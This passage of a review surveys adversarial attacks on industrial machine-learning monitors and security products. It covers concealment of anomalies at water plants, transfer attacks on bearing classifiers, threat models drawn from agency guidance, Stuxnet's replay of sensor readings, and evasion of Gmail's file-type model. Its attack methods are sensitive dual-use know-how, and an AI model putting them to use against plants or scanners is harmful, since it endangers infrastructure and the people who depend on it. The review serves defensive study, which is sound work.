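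A maintenance system can also output a number, such as the hours a machine has left. Overestimating the remaining life then has the same effect as hiding a fault. *RES-HD* (Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli, 2022) describes an earlier experiment by Mode and Hoque on a NASA data set of simulated aircraft engines, in which gradient attacks made predictions of remaining life up to five times worse.

### Transfer between bearing classifiers

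Gungor and colleagues studied transfer attacks on the Case Western data. Their attacker didn't know the target model but had all its training and test data. The attacker trained a WDCNN as a surrogate, altered the test windows using four gradient methods with a perturbation budget of 0.1, and sent them to nine other models.

The table shows results for the sensor at the drive end of the motor. Each value is the accuracy before the attack divided by the accuracy after it, averaged over the methods and over training sets of different sizes.

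| Target models | Accuracy before ÷ after |
|---|---|
| Three hybrids that contain a WDCNN | 2.30 to 2.77 |
| The same hybrids without the WDCNN part | 1.54 to 1.59 |
| Two recurrent networks | 1.42 and 1.52 |
| Hyperdimensional computing | 1.24 |

A model that started at 95% would fall to about 34% with a ratio of 2.77, and to about 77% with a ratio of 1.24. The models that resembled the surrogate did worst, which agrees with Alecci and colleagues' finding that a matching architecture helps an attack transfer.

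Hyperdimensional computing, the paper's proposed method, turns each window into a list of 10,000 numbers and compares it with one such list for each class. Its low ratio may partly reflect how different it is from the surrogate. An attacker who guessed that a plant used this method could build a surrogate of the same type, which Gungor and colleagues didn't test. The ratio is also biased towards models that were poor to begin with. A drop from 60% to 48% gives 1.25, while a drop from 99% to 70% gives 1.41 but leaves the plant with a much better classifier.

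### A simulated chemical plant

The Tennessee Eastman Process simulates a chemical production line, and researchers use it to compare fault-diagnosis methods. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024) used a version with 28 faults and 52 sensor values. Each input covers 32 successive time steps, so it contains 1,664 numbers. They trained three networks, which diagnosed 89% to 91% of unaltered inputs correctly, and ran six attacks on each.

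One of the six attacks is a surrogate attack, in which the attacker trains a separate network on the real network's inputs and outputs. The attacker only has to observe this data and doesn't choose the queries. The table gives the accuracy of a multilayer perceptron under five of the attacks. The budget ε is in units of each sensor's standard deviation.

| Attack | No defence, ε = 0.03 | No defence, ε = 0.30 | Distillation, ε = 0.30 | Adversarial training, ε = 0.30 |
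|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 88% | 50% | 50% | 77% |
| One gradient step | 54% | 46% | 88% | 74% |
| Many gradient steps | 49% | 46% | 88% | 74% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 50% | 24% | 24% | 71% |
| Surrogate | 54% | 31% | 31% | 76% |

At the smaller budget, the surrogate attack did about as much harm as the white-box attacks. Pozdnyakov and colleagues consider it potentially the most dangerous because it also seems the easiest to carry out. At the larger budget, it did more harm than two of the white-box attacks, so those two must have worked badly on this network.

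Testing only with the two gradient attacks would be misleading, as the distillation column shows. Defensive distillation kept accuracy at 88% under both, but gave no protection against the surrogate or the Carlini–Wagner attack. The combined defence that Pozdnyakov and colleagues propose, which adds rounding to adversarial training, has a similar weakness. With this defence, the perceptron at ε = 0.30 kept 84% accuracy against one gradient step but only 44% against many.

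Adversarial training with multi-step attacks was the most consistent defence, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered data from about 89% to 77%. A plant using it would make about twice as many wrong diagnoses in normal operation to protect against an attack that might never happen. Ordinary noise may be the more urgent problem. Random changes of 0.06 standard deviations, which require no knowledge of the network, cut the accuracy of the other two networks from about 90% to 55%. A slightly noisier sensor could presumably have the same effect.

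These figures count every error equally, so they don't show how many faults an attacker could get classified as normal operation. None of the bearing or chemical-plant experiments above tested a universal perturbation.

### Concealing an anomaly at a water plant

Fault classifiers need examples of every fault, which most plants don't have. An anomaly detector learns only what normal operation looks like and raises an alarm when readings differ from it. It has only two outputs, normal and anomalous, so targeted and untargeted attacks are the same.

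*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) assumes that an attacker has already disturbed the water supply, for example by switching pumps, and now falsifies the readings on their way to the detector. The attacker can change a reading by any amount but may control only some of the sensors. The limit is therefore on the number of values changed, which researchers call the L0 norm.

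The detector is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. After training on normal data, it reproduces normal readings well and unusual ones badly. The system averages the squared errors across all sensors and raises an alarm if the average stays above a threshold. Suppose three sensors have errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 and the threshold is 0.1. The average is about 0.29, so the alarm sounds if the errors persist. If the attacker falsifies the third reading so that its error falls to 0.3, and the other errors don't change, the average drops to about 0.05 and the alarm stops.

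Erba and colleagues compared three ways to do this:

- The white-box attacker knows the detector. A program finds the sensor with the largest error, tries values from its normal range, keeps the best one, and moves on until the average is below the threshold or the program runs out of attempts.
- The black-box attacker records normal readings and trains another autoencoder on them. During the attack, this network turns the abnormal readings into normal-looking ones. It never queries the detector, because a failed query could set off the alarm.
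- The replay attacker sends readings recorded at the same time of day on an earlier day.

The experiments tested the attacks on BATADAL, a simulated water network with 43 variables, and on 82 sensors from WADI, a real test installation in Singapore. Without concealment, the detector's recall (the share of abnormal time steps it flags) was 0.60 on BATADAL and 0.68 on WADI. The table shows the recall on WADI with concealment.

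| Sensors controlled | Replay | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 82 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| 30 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Those of one controller | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

An attacker who controls all the variables doesn't need machine learning, since replaying old readings works as well as the white-box attack. On BATADAL, replaying all the variables reduced recall to 0, while the other two methods left it at 0.14. Partial replay can make the detector flag more of the attack than it would without any concealment, because old readings from 30 sensors contradict current readings from the other 52. The paper puts the limit for effective replay at about 95% of the sensors, but its own figures include exceptions. On BATADAL, replaying only one controller's sensors still cut recall from 0.60 to 0.36.

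The figures for four to 30 sensors overstate the attacker's success, because Erba and colleagues picked the sensors after seeing which ones the unrestricted attacks changed most often. The last row is more realistic, since an intruder who takes over one programmable logic controller (a small industrial computer that reads sensors and operates pumps and valves) is limited to the sensors that controller handles. If the black-box attacker also can't see the other sensors, recall is 0.45 on WADI and 0.39 on BATADAL.

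The black-box attack reduced recall to an average of 0.22 even with only 5% of the normal recordings from BATADAL. It also lowered recall on two detectors with different architectures, from 0.63 to 0.12 on one and from 0.67 to 0.18 on the other, when the attacker controlled all the variables. All these detectors learn the same normal behaviour, so the attacker can imitate that behaviour without copying the model.

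### False readings prepared in advance

An attacker may not need to imitate the plant closely. *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) tests attacks that replace sensor readings with values an attacker can prepare in advance, without knowing the process or the detector. The simplest method replaces each sensor's readings with a constant, their long-term average. Another draws random values with the right average and spread, and a third replays old data. The table gives the recall of four published detectors when the attacker controls every sensor they use.

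| What the detector checks | No concealment | Constant | Random | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pattern of one water level | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Rules that link many sensors | 0.47 | 0.0005 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Predicted value of one pressure | 0.28 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.005 |
| Three sensors, now and 100 steps later | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Frozen readings defeated three of the four detectors. In the rule-based detector, most rules apply only when something changes, such as a pump starting, so frozen readings don't trigger them. The pressure detector predicts each value from the previous 20, which is easy if they are all the same. Random values were less effective against this detector because they jump about. When Erba and Tippenhauer reduced the spread of the random values to 80% of normal, the detector's recall fell to 0.05.

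The fourth detector resisted because it checks how sensors relate to each other and how they change over time. When the researchers retrained it without the later readings, constant values reduced recall from 0.99 to 0. When they retrained it on one sensor at two points in time, all the methods succeeded. Replaying readings from all three sensors defeated even the full version, but replaying only two sensors left its recall at 0.77.

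The attacks also work when the attacker controls only four of the 43 sensors. Sending constant values or replaying recorded readings on those four reduced the rule-based detector's recall to about 0.01. A person watching the screen could notice that a water level hadn't changed for hours, and a simple check for frozen sensors would detect constant values but not a replay.

The constants are the closest thing in these experiments to a universal perturbation, because the attacker computes them once and uses them whatever the plant is doing. They aren't strictly universal, because they replace the readings instead of adding the same change to each. Erba and colleagues argue that universal perturbations suit systems that don't change over time, so they built attacks that respond to the current readings. The success of the constants suggests that attacks don't always need to do this.

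The results for individual detectors call for some caution because Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild two of them from published descriptions, and they couldn't reproduce the original results for the rule-based one on two data sets. The pressure detector flagged only 28% of abnormal time steps even before the attack. In a later paper, *Assessing Model-free Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Against Generic Concealment Attacks* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2023), they point out that developers validate such detectors on public data with few attacks, so nobody knows how well the detectors resist concealment in general.

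Knowing the detector still helps the attacker. In *White-box Concealment Attacks Against Anomaly Detectors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Erba and Tippenhauer extend white-box concealment to detectors that aren't neural networks, and report that it has to alter fewer samples than earlier black-box attacks.

### Which changes are physically possible

The experiments gave their attackers very different powers. In the table, "individual" means that the attacker computes new values for each input.

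| Study | Data | Knowledge | Goal | Scope | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Yan | Bearing vibration | White-box | Any error | Individual | Every reading of one sensor | 92% to 99.95% success |
| Chen and Yan | Bearing vibration | White-box | Chosen class | Individual | Every reading of one sensor | 0% to 96.5% success |
| Habibollahi Najaf Abadi | Bearing features | Gray-box | Any error | Individual | All 12 features | F1 score of 0.52 to 0.99 |
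| Gungor and colleagues | Bearing vibration | Training data, not the model | Any error | Individual | Every reading in the window | Accuracy divided by 1.24 to 2.77 |
| Pozdnyakov and colleagues | Simulated chemical plant | White-box or surrogate | Any error | Individual | All 52 sensors | Accuracy of 46% to 54% at ε = 0.03 |
| Erba and colleagues | Water test installation | White-box | Hide anomaly | Individual | 4 of 82 sensors | Recall from 0.68 to 0.12 |
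| Erba and colleagues | Water test installation | Black-box | Hide anomaly | Individual | 4 of 82 sensors | Recall from 0.68 to 0.27 |
| Erba and Tippenhauer | Simulated water network | Black-box | Hide anomaly | Prepared in advance | 4 of 43 sensors | Recall from 0.47 to 0.01 |

The attackers in the bearing and chemical-plant studies could change every number separately. In a real process, many of those numbers depend on each other. For example, if a tank has a surface of 100 square metres, an inflow of 60 cubic metres an hour and an outflow of 40, its level must rise by 20 centimetres an hour. An attacker who reports a constant level but leaves the flow readings unchanged creates a discrepancy that grows to 80 centimetres in four hours. To remove it, the attacker must also falsify a flow reading, which may then have to agree with readings from the next tank downstream. A perturbation that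 is tiny by the L-infinity norm can therefore still violate conservation of mass.

The rules for equipment are simpler. A pump is on or off, so a status of 0.6 would look suspicious. Erba and colleagues therefore round such values to the nearest valid state after the black-box network produces them. They also note that the reported speed of a pump must be zero when it is off.

The features in the maintenance study are also linked by exact formulas. For example, the crest factor is the peak divided by the root mean square, a measure of the vibration's average size. If the peak is 3 and the root mean square is 1, the crest factor is 3, and lowering the peak and root mean square by 0.03 each raises it to about 3.06. In an example from Habibollahi Najaf Abadi, the attack lowered all three features by 0.03 on their own standardised scales, with no check that any vibration could have the resulting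 combination.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020), a paper mainly about malware, distinguishes between attacks in the feature space and attacks in the problem space. A feature-space attack changes the numbers that a classifier receives, while a problem-space attack has to find a change to the real object, such as a program that must still run afterwards, that produces suitable features. For a bearing, the real object is the machine or at least the recorded waveform. An attacker therefore needs a vibration that produces the altered features, unless they can overwrite the twelve features inside the monitoring computer.

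Chen and Yan changed the raw readings, which avoids impossible features but can still produce physically impossible vibrations. A monitoring system may also smooth its signal before classifying it. If the filter averages each reading with the previous one, a perturbation that alternates between +0.01 and −0.01 vanishes, while a slow drift passes almost unchanged. The machine's housing and the sensor also weaken some frequencies more than others. An attacker who knows the filter can include it when computing the gradient, but has fewer useful directions in which to perturb the signal.

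An attack must also be computed before the next reading arrives. On WADI, where new readings arrive every second, the white-box search took 0.6 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.41, so it would sometimes have finished too late. The black-box network took about 5 milliseconds. Even that would be slow for live vibration data, because a bearing sensor that takes 12,000 readings a second produces 60 in 5 milliseconds.

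### The limits of recorded data

In most of these experiments, the researchers altered recorded data and gave it to a model. Recorded data doesn't react to an attack as a plant would. Erba and Tippenhauer distinguish two places where an attacker can falsify a reading. Falsifying it between the controller and the detector affects only the monitoring, and an experiment on recorded data can represent this fairly well. Falsifying it between the sensor and the controller also changes what the plant does. If a controller receives a false low water level, it may start a pump, and every later reading will differ from the recording. Recorded data can't show whether the attack would still work by then, or whether a safety system would have stopped the plant.

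Even in the first case, an attack can be hard to hide when it ends. Erba and Tippenhauer found that their false readings didn't completely hide some attacks on a water treatment installation, probably because the process was still in an abnormal state when the attack ended and the true readings returned. The attacker would have to keep falsifying the readings until the plant had recovered. The recordings can have similar flaws. The original BATADAL data contain an attack meant to make a tank overflow, and *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) calls the recorded course of events unrealistic because the tank should need time to drain the excess water. Erba and colleagues used a new version of the data without the built-in concealment.

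The bearing recordings come from a laboratory rig with a two-horsepower motor, and the experimenters deliberately made each fault at a single point. The recordings therefore can't show how well an attack would work on data from a bearing that wears out gradually among other machines.

Erba and colleagues also ran their detector live on the WADI installation. They caused five disturbances, lasting between one and 22 minutes. The detector detected four of them when the readings were genuine and none when either the white-box or the black-box attack concealed them. The test shows that both attacks can keep up with live data arriving every ten seconds. But the researchers simulated the falsification instead of breaking into the network, and they let the attacker control all 62 sensors.

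## What an attacker can know and do in a working plant

In the industrial experiments, the researchers chose what the attacker could see and change. In a real plant, this depends on where the model runs and what it connects to. Nine security agencies from seven countries describe common arrangements in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. The document is guidance and covers possible as well as established uses of AI, so it shows what a well-designed plant would permit, not how most plants work.

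### Where the models run

The agencies follow the Purdue model, a widely used scheme that divides a company's equipment into levels.

| Level | Equipment | Possible use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | None, but they supply the data |
| 1 | Programmable logic controllers | Small pre-trained classifiers, for example to detect anomalies |
| 2 | Control-room systems | Models that warn operators of early signs of equipment trouble |
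| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the historian (a database of past readings) | Models that predict when equipment needs maintenance |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Analysis of exported plant data, and language models |

A bearing monitor would probably run at level 2 or 3, though a small one could run on a controller. The separation between levels limits what an intruder can do. An intruder who takes over a controller can falsify the readings it passes on, but may be unable to reach the maintenance server two levels up. Access to that server may allow an intruder to copy the model and the stored readings, but not change what the controllers receive.

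### Suppliers, cloud links and human review

Some OT devices have built-in AI, and some of these need an internet connection to work. CISA and its partners advise owners to ask suppliers where the model runs, whether it can work without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud, and how the supplier uses the plant's data. The answers affect security because anyone who buys a device can examine a model stored inside it. Buyers can't do this with a model in the cloud, but attackers could get in through the cloud connection, for example by stealing a password or breaking into the supplier's systems.

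The agencies also recommend pushing data out of the plant to the AI system without giving that system lasting access to the OT network. Where data go to the business network, they recommend one-way transfer. This makes it hard for one intruder to both falsify the original readings and see the model's outputs. An intruder at a controller can change the readings that leave the plant but cannot see the model's outputs. An intruder in the business network may be able to alter the exported copy and see the outputs, which is enough for a query attack. Such an attack could hide a fault from the model, but the screens in the plant would still show the true readings.

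For maintenance, the agencies describe a model that can read plant data and make recommendations but can't control anything. People decide what to do. Their review protects much better against false alarms than against hidden faults. If an attack makes a healthy bearing look damaged, a technician can inspect the bearing before replacing it, but if an attack hides real damage, the model makes no recommendation for anyone to review.

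Staff can close some of this gap by checking the machine with separate vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses, as the agencies suggest. These checks can reveal a hidden fault only if staff do them even when the model reports no problem. The agencies say little about that case in their own example, a fictional company that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk they list is that the company might replace equipment too early.

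### Four kinds of attacker

The table applies these arrangements to four attackers. The entries are inferences from the guidance, and individual plants will differ.

| Attacker | Read the parameters | Query the model | See its output | Alter its input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | No | No | No | Only by disturbing the machine or sensor physically |
| Intruder on the plant network | If they reach the device that runs the model | By falsifying live data, or offline with a copy | If they reach the server or display | Yes, for the devices and links they control |
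| Insider | Some engineers can | Perhaps on a test system | Usually | For sensors they can touch or data they can edit |
| Supplier, or owner of the same product | The supplier can, and a buyer perhaps | Without limit on their own copy | On their own copy | Only with remote access to the plant |

An outsider gets no feedback from the model, so they can't run a score-based or label-only attack. They could train a surrogate on public bearing recordings and hope that the attack transfers, but the plant's sensors, machines and model may all be different. They would also need a way to deliver the perturbation. Someone who shakes a machine's housing would need a universal perturbation that works at any time shift, and none of the industrial experiments tested one.

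An intruder on the plant network can do much more. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes intruders who connected to controllers over the internet with the manufacturers' own programming software and copied the project files, which contain a controller's program. If the controller runs a trained classifier, those files may include its parameters, which the intruder could use on another computer to compute a white-box attack. The FBI doesn't report that anyone has done this.

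An intruder who can't get the model can still record the plant's data and train a surrogate, as in the experiments on the chemical plant and the water systems. This is a gray-box attack if the recordings resemble the model's training data. Querying the live monitor is a poor option because each window of false data could set off the alarm. The queries would also leave a record in a plant that follows the agencies' advice to log the model's inputs and outputs. Hiding a fault requires a targeted attack, whichever method the intruder uses.

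Insiders differ in their access to the model. A technician who sees the alarms could loosen a sensor, watch the display and try again, which amounts to a very slow label-only attack. An engineer who maintains the model may have its parameters, its training data and a test system, which is everything a white-box attack needs. Both have easier ways to hide a fault, since the technician can dismiss a warning without inspecting the machine and the engineer can raise the alarm threshold. But those actions may leave a record that identifies the person responsible, whereas a small perturbation might pass for sensor noise to anyone checking the log.

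A supplier has the parameters of its own model and, if the product sends data to the cloud, perhaps the plant's readings and the model's outputs too. A supplier that can install updates could replace the model, so it hardly needs an adversarial example. Someone who only owns the same product has no such control over the plant, but can study their own copy for as long as they like.

### When white-box access is easier than queries

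Black-box attacks are the realistic case for an open cloud service, but an outsider can't query a closed plant monitor at all. If the same monitor is on sale, the outsider can buy one, query it without risk and try to extract the parameters. White-box access to a copy may then be easier to get than black-box access to the monitor in the plant.

A purchased copy may not match the plant's version exactly. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) argue that customers run the same product with such different settings that a purchased copy doesn't give an attacker accurate knowledge. This is a good objection, but the mismatch may only force the attacker to use a larger perturbation.

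Suppose the three-score bearing classifier is a commercial product. On a purchased copy, the attacker finds that lowering both numbers by 0.41 hides all three example faults. But one plant has adjusted its monitor so that "normal" has a fixed score of 0.8 instead of 1. The same attack there changes the recordings (1.3, 0.9) and (1.4, 1.1) to (0.89, 0.49) and (0.99, 0.69), and both still set off the alarm. An attacker who expects such adjustments can lower both numbers by 0.61, which hides all three faults on either version. If the plant had retrained the model on its own data, the differences could be larger and harder to predict.

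Owning a copy of the product doesn't let an attacker change anything in the plant. The most capable attacker would compute the attack on a purchased copy and deliver it through an intrusion into the plant. A universal perturbation suits this approach because the attacker can prepare it before the intrusion and try it at every plant that uses the product.

### Intrusions in 2026

Warnings from 2026 show that intruders do reach plant equipment. The FBI and six other US agencies said an Iranian-affiliated group had been disrupting controllers since at least March, in sectors including water, energy and government services. Kovacs (2026), in the news story *CISA*, reports that attackers targeted about 100 internet-exposed US water systems in July.

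In August, the NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts that are disguised as monitoring tools but can read and change a controller's memory, settings and program. The agencies judged that the attackers were exploring their targets and preparing for later disruption. They also warned that owners who rely on outside service providers may not know their controllers are exposed. In *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026), Brian Proctor, head of the industrial security company Frenos, says AI has greatly shortened the path from a published vulnerability to a working script.

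A laboratory test suggests that such an intrusion could be fast. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the consultancy Booz Allen tested AI models in an isolated OT laboratory. The models met every objective in eight scenarios and took just over 16 minutes to get from a compromised perimeter to the industrial control network.

On December 5, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) of AI-enabled campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) The technical details concern internet-facing applications, passwords and cloud accounts, so the warning is more relevant to access to cloud-hosted models and exported data than to access to sensors. Skinner (2026), in *FBI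 issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools, including some on critical infrastructure organisations.

All this evidence is about access. The advisories describe AI as a tool for breaking in, but they don't describe perturbations that fool a plant's predictive models. The FBI's closest warning is about hidden instructions in e-mails and invoices, which can mislead AI tools that read text. Easier intrusions make the second row of the table more important, but they don't make adversarial examples proportionally more likely, because an intruder who can rewrite a controller's program has more direct ways to do damage.

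### Replaying old readings

Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, is the best-known example of a direct method. According to Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017, first published in 2013), the malicious code placed itself between a controller's program and its electrical inputs and outputs. At first it passed all signals on unchanged. When a specific combination of process conditions occurred, it recorded the sensor values for 21 seconds and then played them back in a loop for as long as the attack lasted. The operators' screens showed normal operation, and the alarm software and the controller's legitimate program, which kept running, received the same false values.

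Stuxnet replayed normal readings, so a trained monitor that received only those values would presumably have reported normal operation. This required no gradient, surrogate or knowledge of a classifier. The Iranian-affiliated intruders of 2026 also tampered with plant systems directly. The FBI reports that they falsified operators' displays and disabled alarm and shutdown logic, so that equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning. At one site, they loaded a program that kept much of the original logic but overrode its instructions for staying within safe limits.

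These cases support the view that an intruder who can rewrite sensor data doesn't need an adversarial example, provided the intruder controls every reading that could reveal the attack. In the water experiments, replaying only some of the sensors often revealed the attack, while values computed to fit the remaining sensors worked much better. Those values could differ from the true ones by any amount, so the result shows the benefit of consistent readings, not small changes.

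Redundant sensors give an intruder a reason to keep the change small. Suppose two sensors measure the temperature of the same bearing, and the system raises an alarm if they differ by more than 2 degrees. The intruder controls one of them. If the true temperature rises from 70 to 85 degrees while the intruder replays the old reading of 70, the sensors differ by 15 degrees and the alarm goes off. A perturbation of at most 2 degrees passes the check, so the tolerance between the sensors acts as the perturbation budget ε.

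The altered sensor still reports at least 83 degrees, so a fixed limit of 80 would stop the attack. A perturbation this small can help the intruder only if the fault shows up as a subtle pattern that the classifier detects and simpler checks miss. Early bearing damage may be such a fault. Even then, the classifier might also use the second sensor, and the intruder would have to overcome that sensor's evidence without changing its readings.

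Small changes to live readings have other advantages over a replay. If an operator speeds up a motor, its vibration should change, but a recording won't. A looped recording also repeats its noise exactly. At 12,000 readings a second, a 21-second loop repeats every 252,000 readings, which a simple program could detect. A small perturbation keeps the motor's response and its natural noise. If a controller uses the same readings to run the machine, a small change is also less likely than a replay to disturb the process and reveal the attack.

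An attacker who shakes the machine can only add to its true vibration, not replace the sensor's signal with a recording. Fooling the classifier through the sensor may therefore require a computed perturbation. If the attacker only wants to stop the monitoring, cutting the cable or damaging the sensor would be easier.

### Comparison with network intrusion detection

Researchers have examined in more detail whether adversarial examples are practical against network intrusion detection systems, which look for attacks in computer traffic. In a study first posted in 2023 and revised in March 2026, elShehaby and Matrawy drew up an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into the conditions it requires. They concluded that most attack routes in research papers depend on conditions that a real attacker would struggle to meet.

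In many studies, the attacker changes the detector's input features directly, but an outsider can only change the packets, which must still be valid and carry out the attack. The features are also linked, so an attacker can't, for example, make a connection last longer while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions. Some features also depend on the victim's replies. Outsiders can't see what the detector decides, so they can't use ordinary query attacks.

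elShehaby and Matrawy identify three routes that might work. An attacker could make random changes, learn about the detector's decisions indirectly through a side channel, or train a surrogate with up-to-date knowledge of the detector's training data. They say that a practical attack must be black-box, but the surrogate route is gray-box in the terms used here, since it requires knowledge of the training data. They themselves object to studies that call an attack black-box although the attacker knows the detector's features.

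They also ask why an attacker who controls the detector would bother with gradients when trial and error would do. This is a good argument against using gradients, but not against adversarial examples, because an input found by trial and error is still an adversarial example, and the search for it is a query attack.

The lack of feedback applies to plant monitors as well, but plants differ from networks in other ways. Someone attacking a network writes their own traffic, so they always control part of the detector's input. An outsider at a plant is in a weaker position because they don't produce the vibration being monitored. An intruder who can rewrite sensor data is in a stronger one, because a false reading only has to look plausible, while a malicious packet must also carry out the attack. Compared with attacks on a network, gradient attacks on a plant may therefore be even less practical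 for outsiders but more practical for intruders.

Retraining is another obstacle. In experiments, elShehaby and Matrawy found that continuous retraining on new data can weaken gradient attacks, even if the new data include no adversarial examples. CISA and its partners advise plants to update their models regularly, mainly to keep them accurate. After an update, a perturbation made with an old copy of the model may no longer work. The protection would depend on how often the plant retrains and how much the model changes each time.

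The same two researchers returned to the question in May 2026 with *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026), which calls gradient attacks "not particularly practical" in this field. They still gave their attacker full access, as a worst case, and tested about 2,200 model configurations. A network with one hidden layer and 30 features did best. At a budget of 0.5, attacks against it succeeded less than 30% of the time, compared with more than 50% for deeper networks that used all the features and had adversarial training.

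That result may overstate how robust the small network is. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute part of its advantage to gradient masking, since the neurons they chose have a gradient of zero for negative inputs. All three attacks in the new study use gradients. An attack that uses only scores could test whether the small network is harder to fool in general or only harder to attack with gradients.

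## Tests of live products and recorded attacks

Most evidence about attacks on live systems comes from security software, such as malware scanners and phishing detectors. Some of it comes from researchers who tested a product and told the vendor, and some from attacks by criminals who wanted money. Reports of "real-world" attacks often mix the two. *Case Studies Page*, part of a public catalogue of attacks on machine learning, calls its entries "real world attacks on production ML systems", but some were carried out by security researchers and red teams, who attack a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses. Such tests can show that an attack works on the real product, but not that a criminal would use it.

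### A malicious file sent through Gmail

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, attacked Gmail's malware scanning with the Gmail team's permission. Running every specialised scanner on every attachment would be too slow and expensive, so Gmail first looks for signs of known malware, then identifies the file's type and sends the file to a scanner for that type. Magika, a neural network that reads 1,536 bytes of each file, is one of the programs that identify the type. If an attacker can make Magika mistake a PDF for something else, the file may never reach the PDF scanner.

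Google had published Magika's parameters, and Gmail was using the same ones, so the researchers could compute gradients for the live model without breaking into any system. The attack was therefore white-box, although the paper's title mentions transferable attacks. The researchers limited the number of bytes they changed (the L0 norm) and chose those bytes separately for each file.

Changing five bytes per file made Magika misidentify the type of 90% of 1,130 test files. Many of those changes would have damaged the file, so the researchers then changed only bytes that don't affect how a file works, such as those in comments. Under this restriction, they needed 13 bytes to reach 90% on seven common formats, and they reached 100% with more bytes.

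These rates are for Magika alone. Nasr and colleagues demonstrated the complete bypass with one malicious PDF, which Gmail delivered to a second account of theirs. They had picked a file that popular antivirus programs didn't recognise, and they also had to get past other file-type checks and some rules based on the file's name. The test shows that the bypass was possible, but one file isn't enough to estimate its success rate. The 90% also counts any wrong file type as a success, although some of the wrong scanners might still recognise the malware.

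The researchers then looked for a fix that would let Google keep a public version of Magika while Gmail used a different one. Retraining the model from a new random start cut the success rate of ten-byte changes from 90% to 35% for an attacker with one surrogate, but an attacker who trained many surrogates recovered most of the loss. Adversarial training against 15-byte changes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to below 90%, which would be a serious drawback for a service that scans billions of e-mails.

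Gmail adopted a fix that uses a secret key and a single round of AES encryption to scramble a file's bytes before the model reads them. Changing one byte then changes the model's input in a way an attacker can't predict without the key. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers tried more rounds, which hide the patterns the model needs. With one round, an attacker with 512 surrogate models trained on other keys succeeded on only 20% of files, even with 50 changed bytes. Some of those successes may have been ordinary errors, because changing that many bytes at random can also mislead the model.

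The drop from 90% to 20% doesn't measure how much more robust the model became, because the first attacker had the model's parameters and the second didn't. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full access could still succeed. The fix replaces a published model with one that depends on a small secret, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle. Changing that secret is less convenient than changing an ordinary key, because it requires training a new model.

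### An antivirus program and a spam filter

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, review two earlier tests of security products. One was of the antivirus program Cylance, which combined a trained detector with a list of exceptions meant to prevent false alarms. Researchers worked out the list from the product itself and copied strings associated with it into malicious files, which the program then classified as harmless. The same strings could be reused in many files, so the attack was universal. The researchers had rediscovered the spammers' trick of adding "good words" to messages, which was in the literature by 2005.

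Raff and colleagues classify the Cylance attack as white-box, although it required no gradients. The attackers had access because antivirus companies sell their products to home users, so anyone can reverse-engineer a copy.

The second product was Proofpoint's e-mail filter. It added information to the e-mails it processed, and researchers used this information to train a surrogate and then carried out a transfer attack on the real filter. Raff and colleagues consider the risk low because the attack left other parts of Proofpoint's detection system untouched. They cite Proofpoint's own response for this, and a vendor has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

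### A contest won with 320 queries

In 2021, machine-learning security companies ran a contest in evading phishing detectors. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) obtained the organisers' records for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Contestants had to alter the code of ten supplied phishing pages without changing how the pages looked on screen. Each of seven detectors returned a phishing probability for any page submitted, and a probability below 0.1 counted as an evasion. Four teams achieved all 70 evasions, and the organisers ranked them by the number of queries they had used.

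| Rank | Queries | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Expert changes to the page code |
| 2 | 343 | Not published |
| 3 | 608 | Domain expertise |
| 4 | 9,982 | Probably automated |

The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, submitted their last entry on day 42, while the third-placed contestant, working alone, had finished by day 12. The winning attack used the fewest queries, but it may have taken far more human effort than the others. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that query counts alone are a poor measure of the effort an attack takes.

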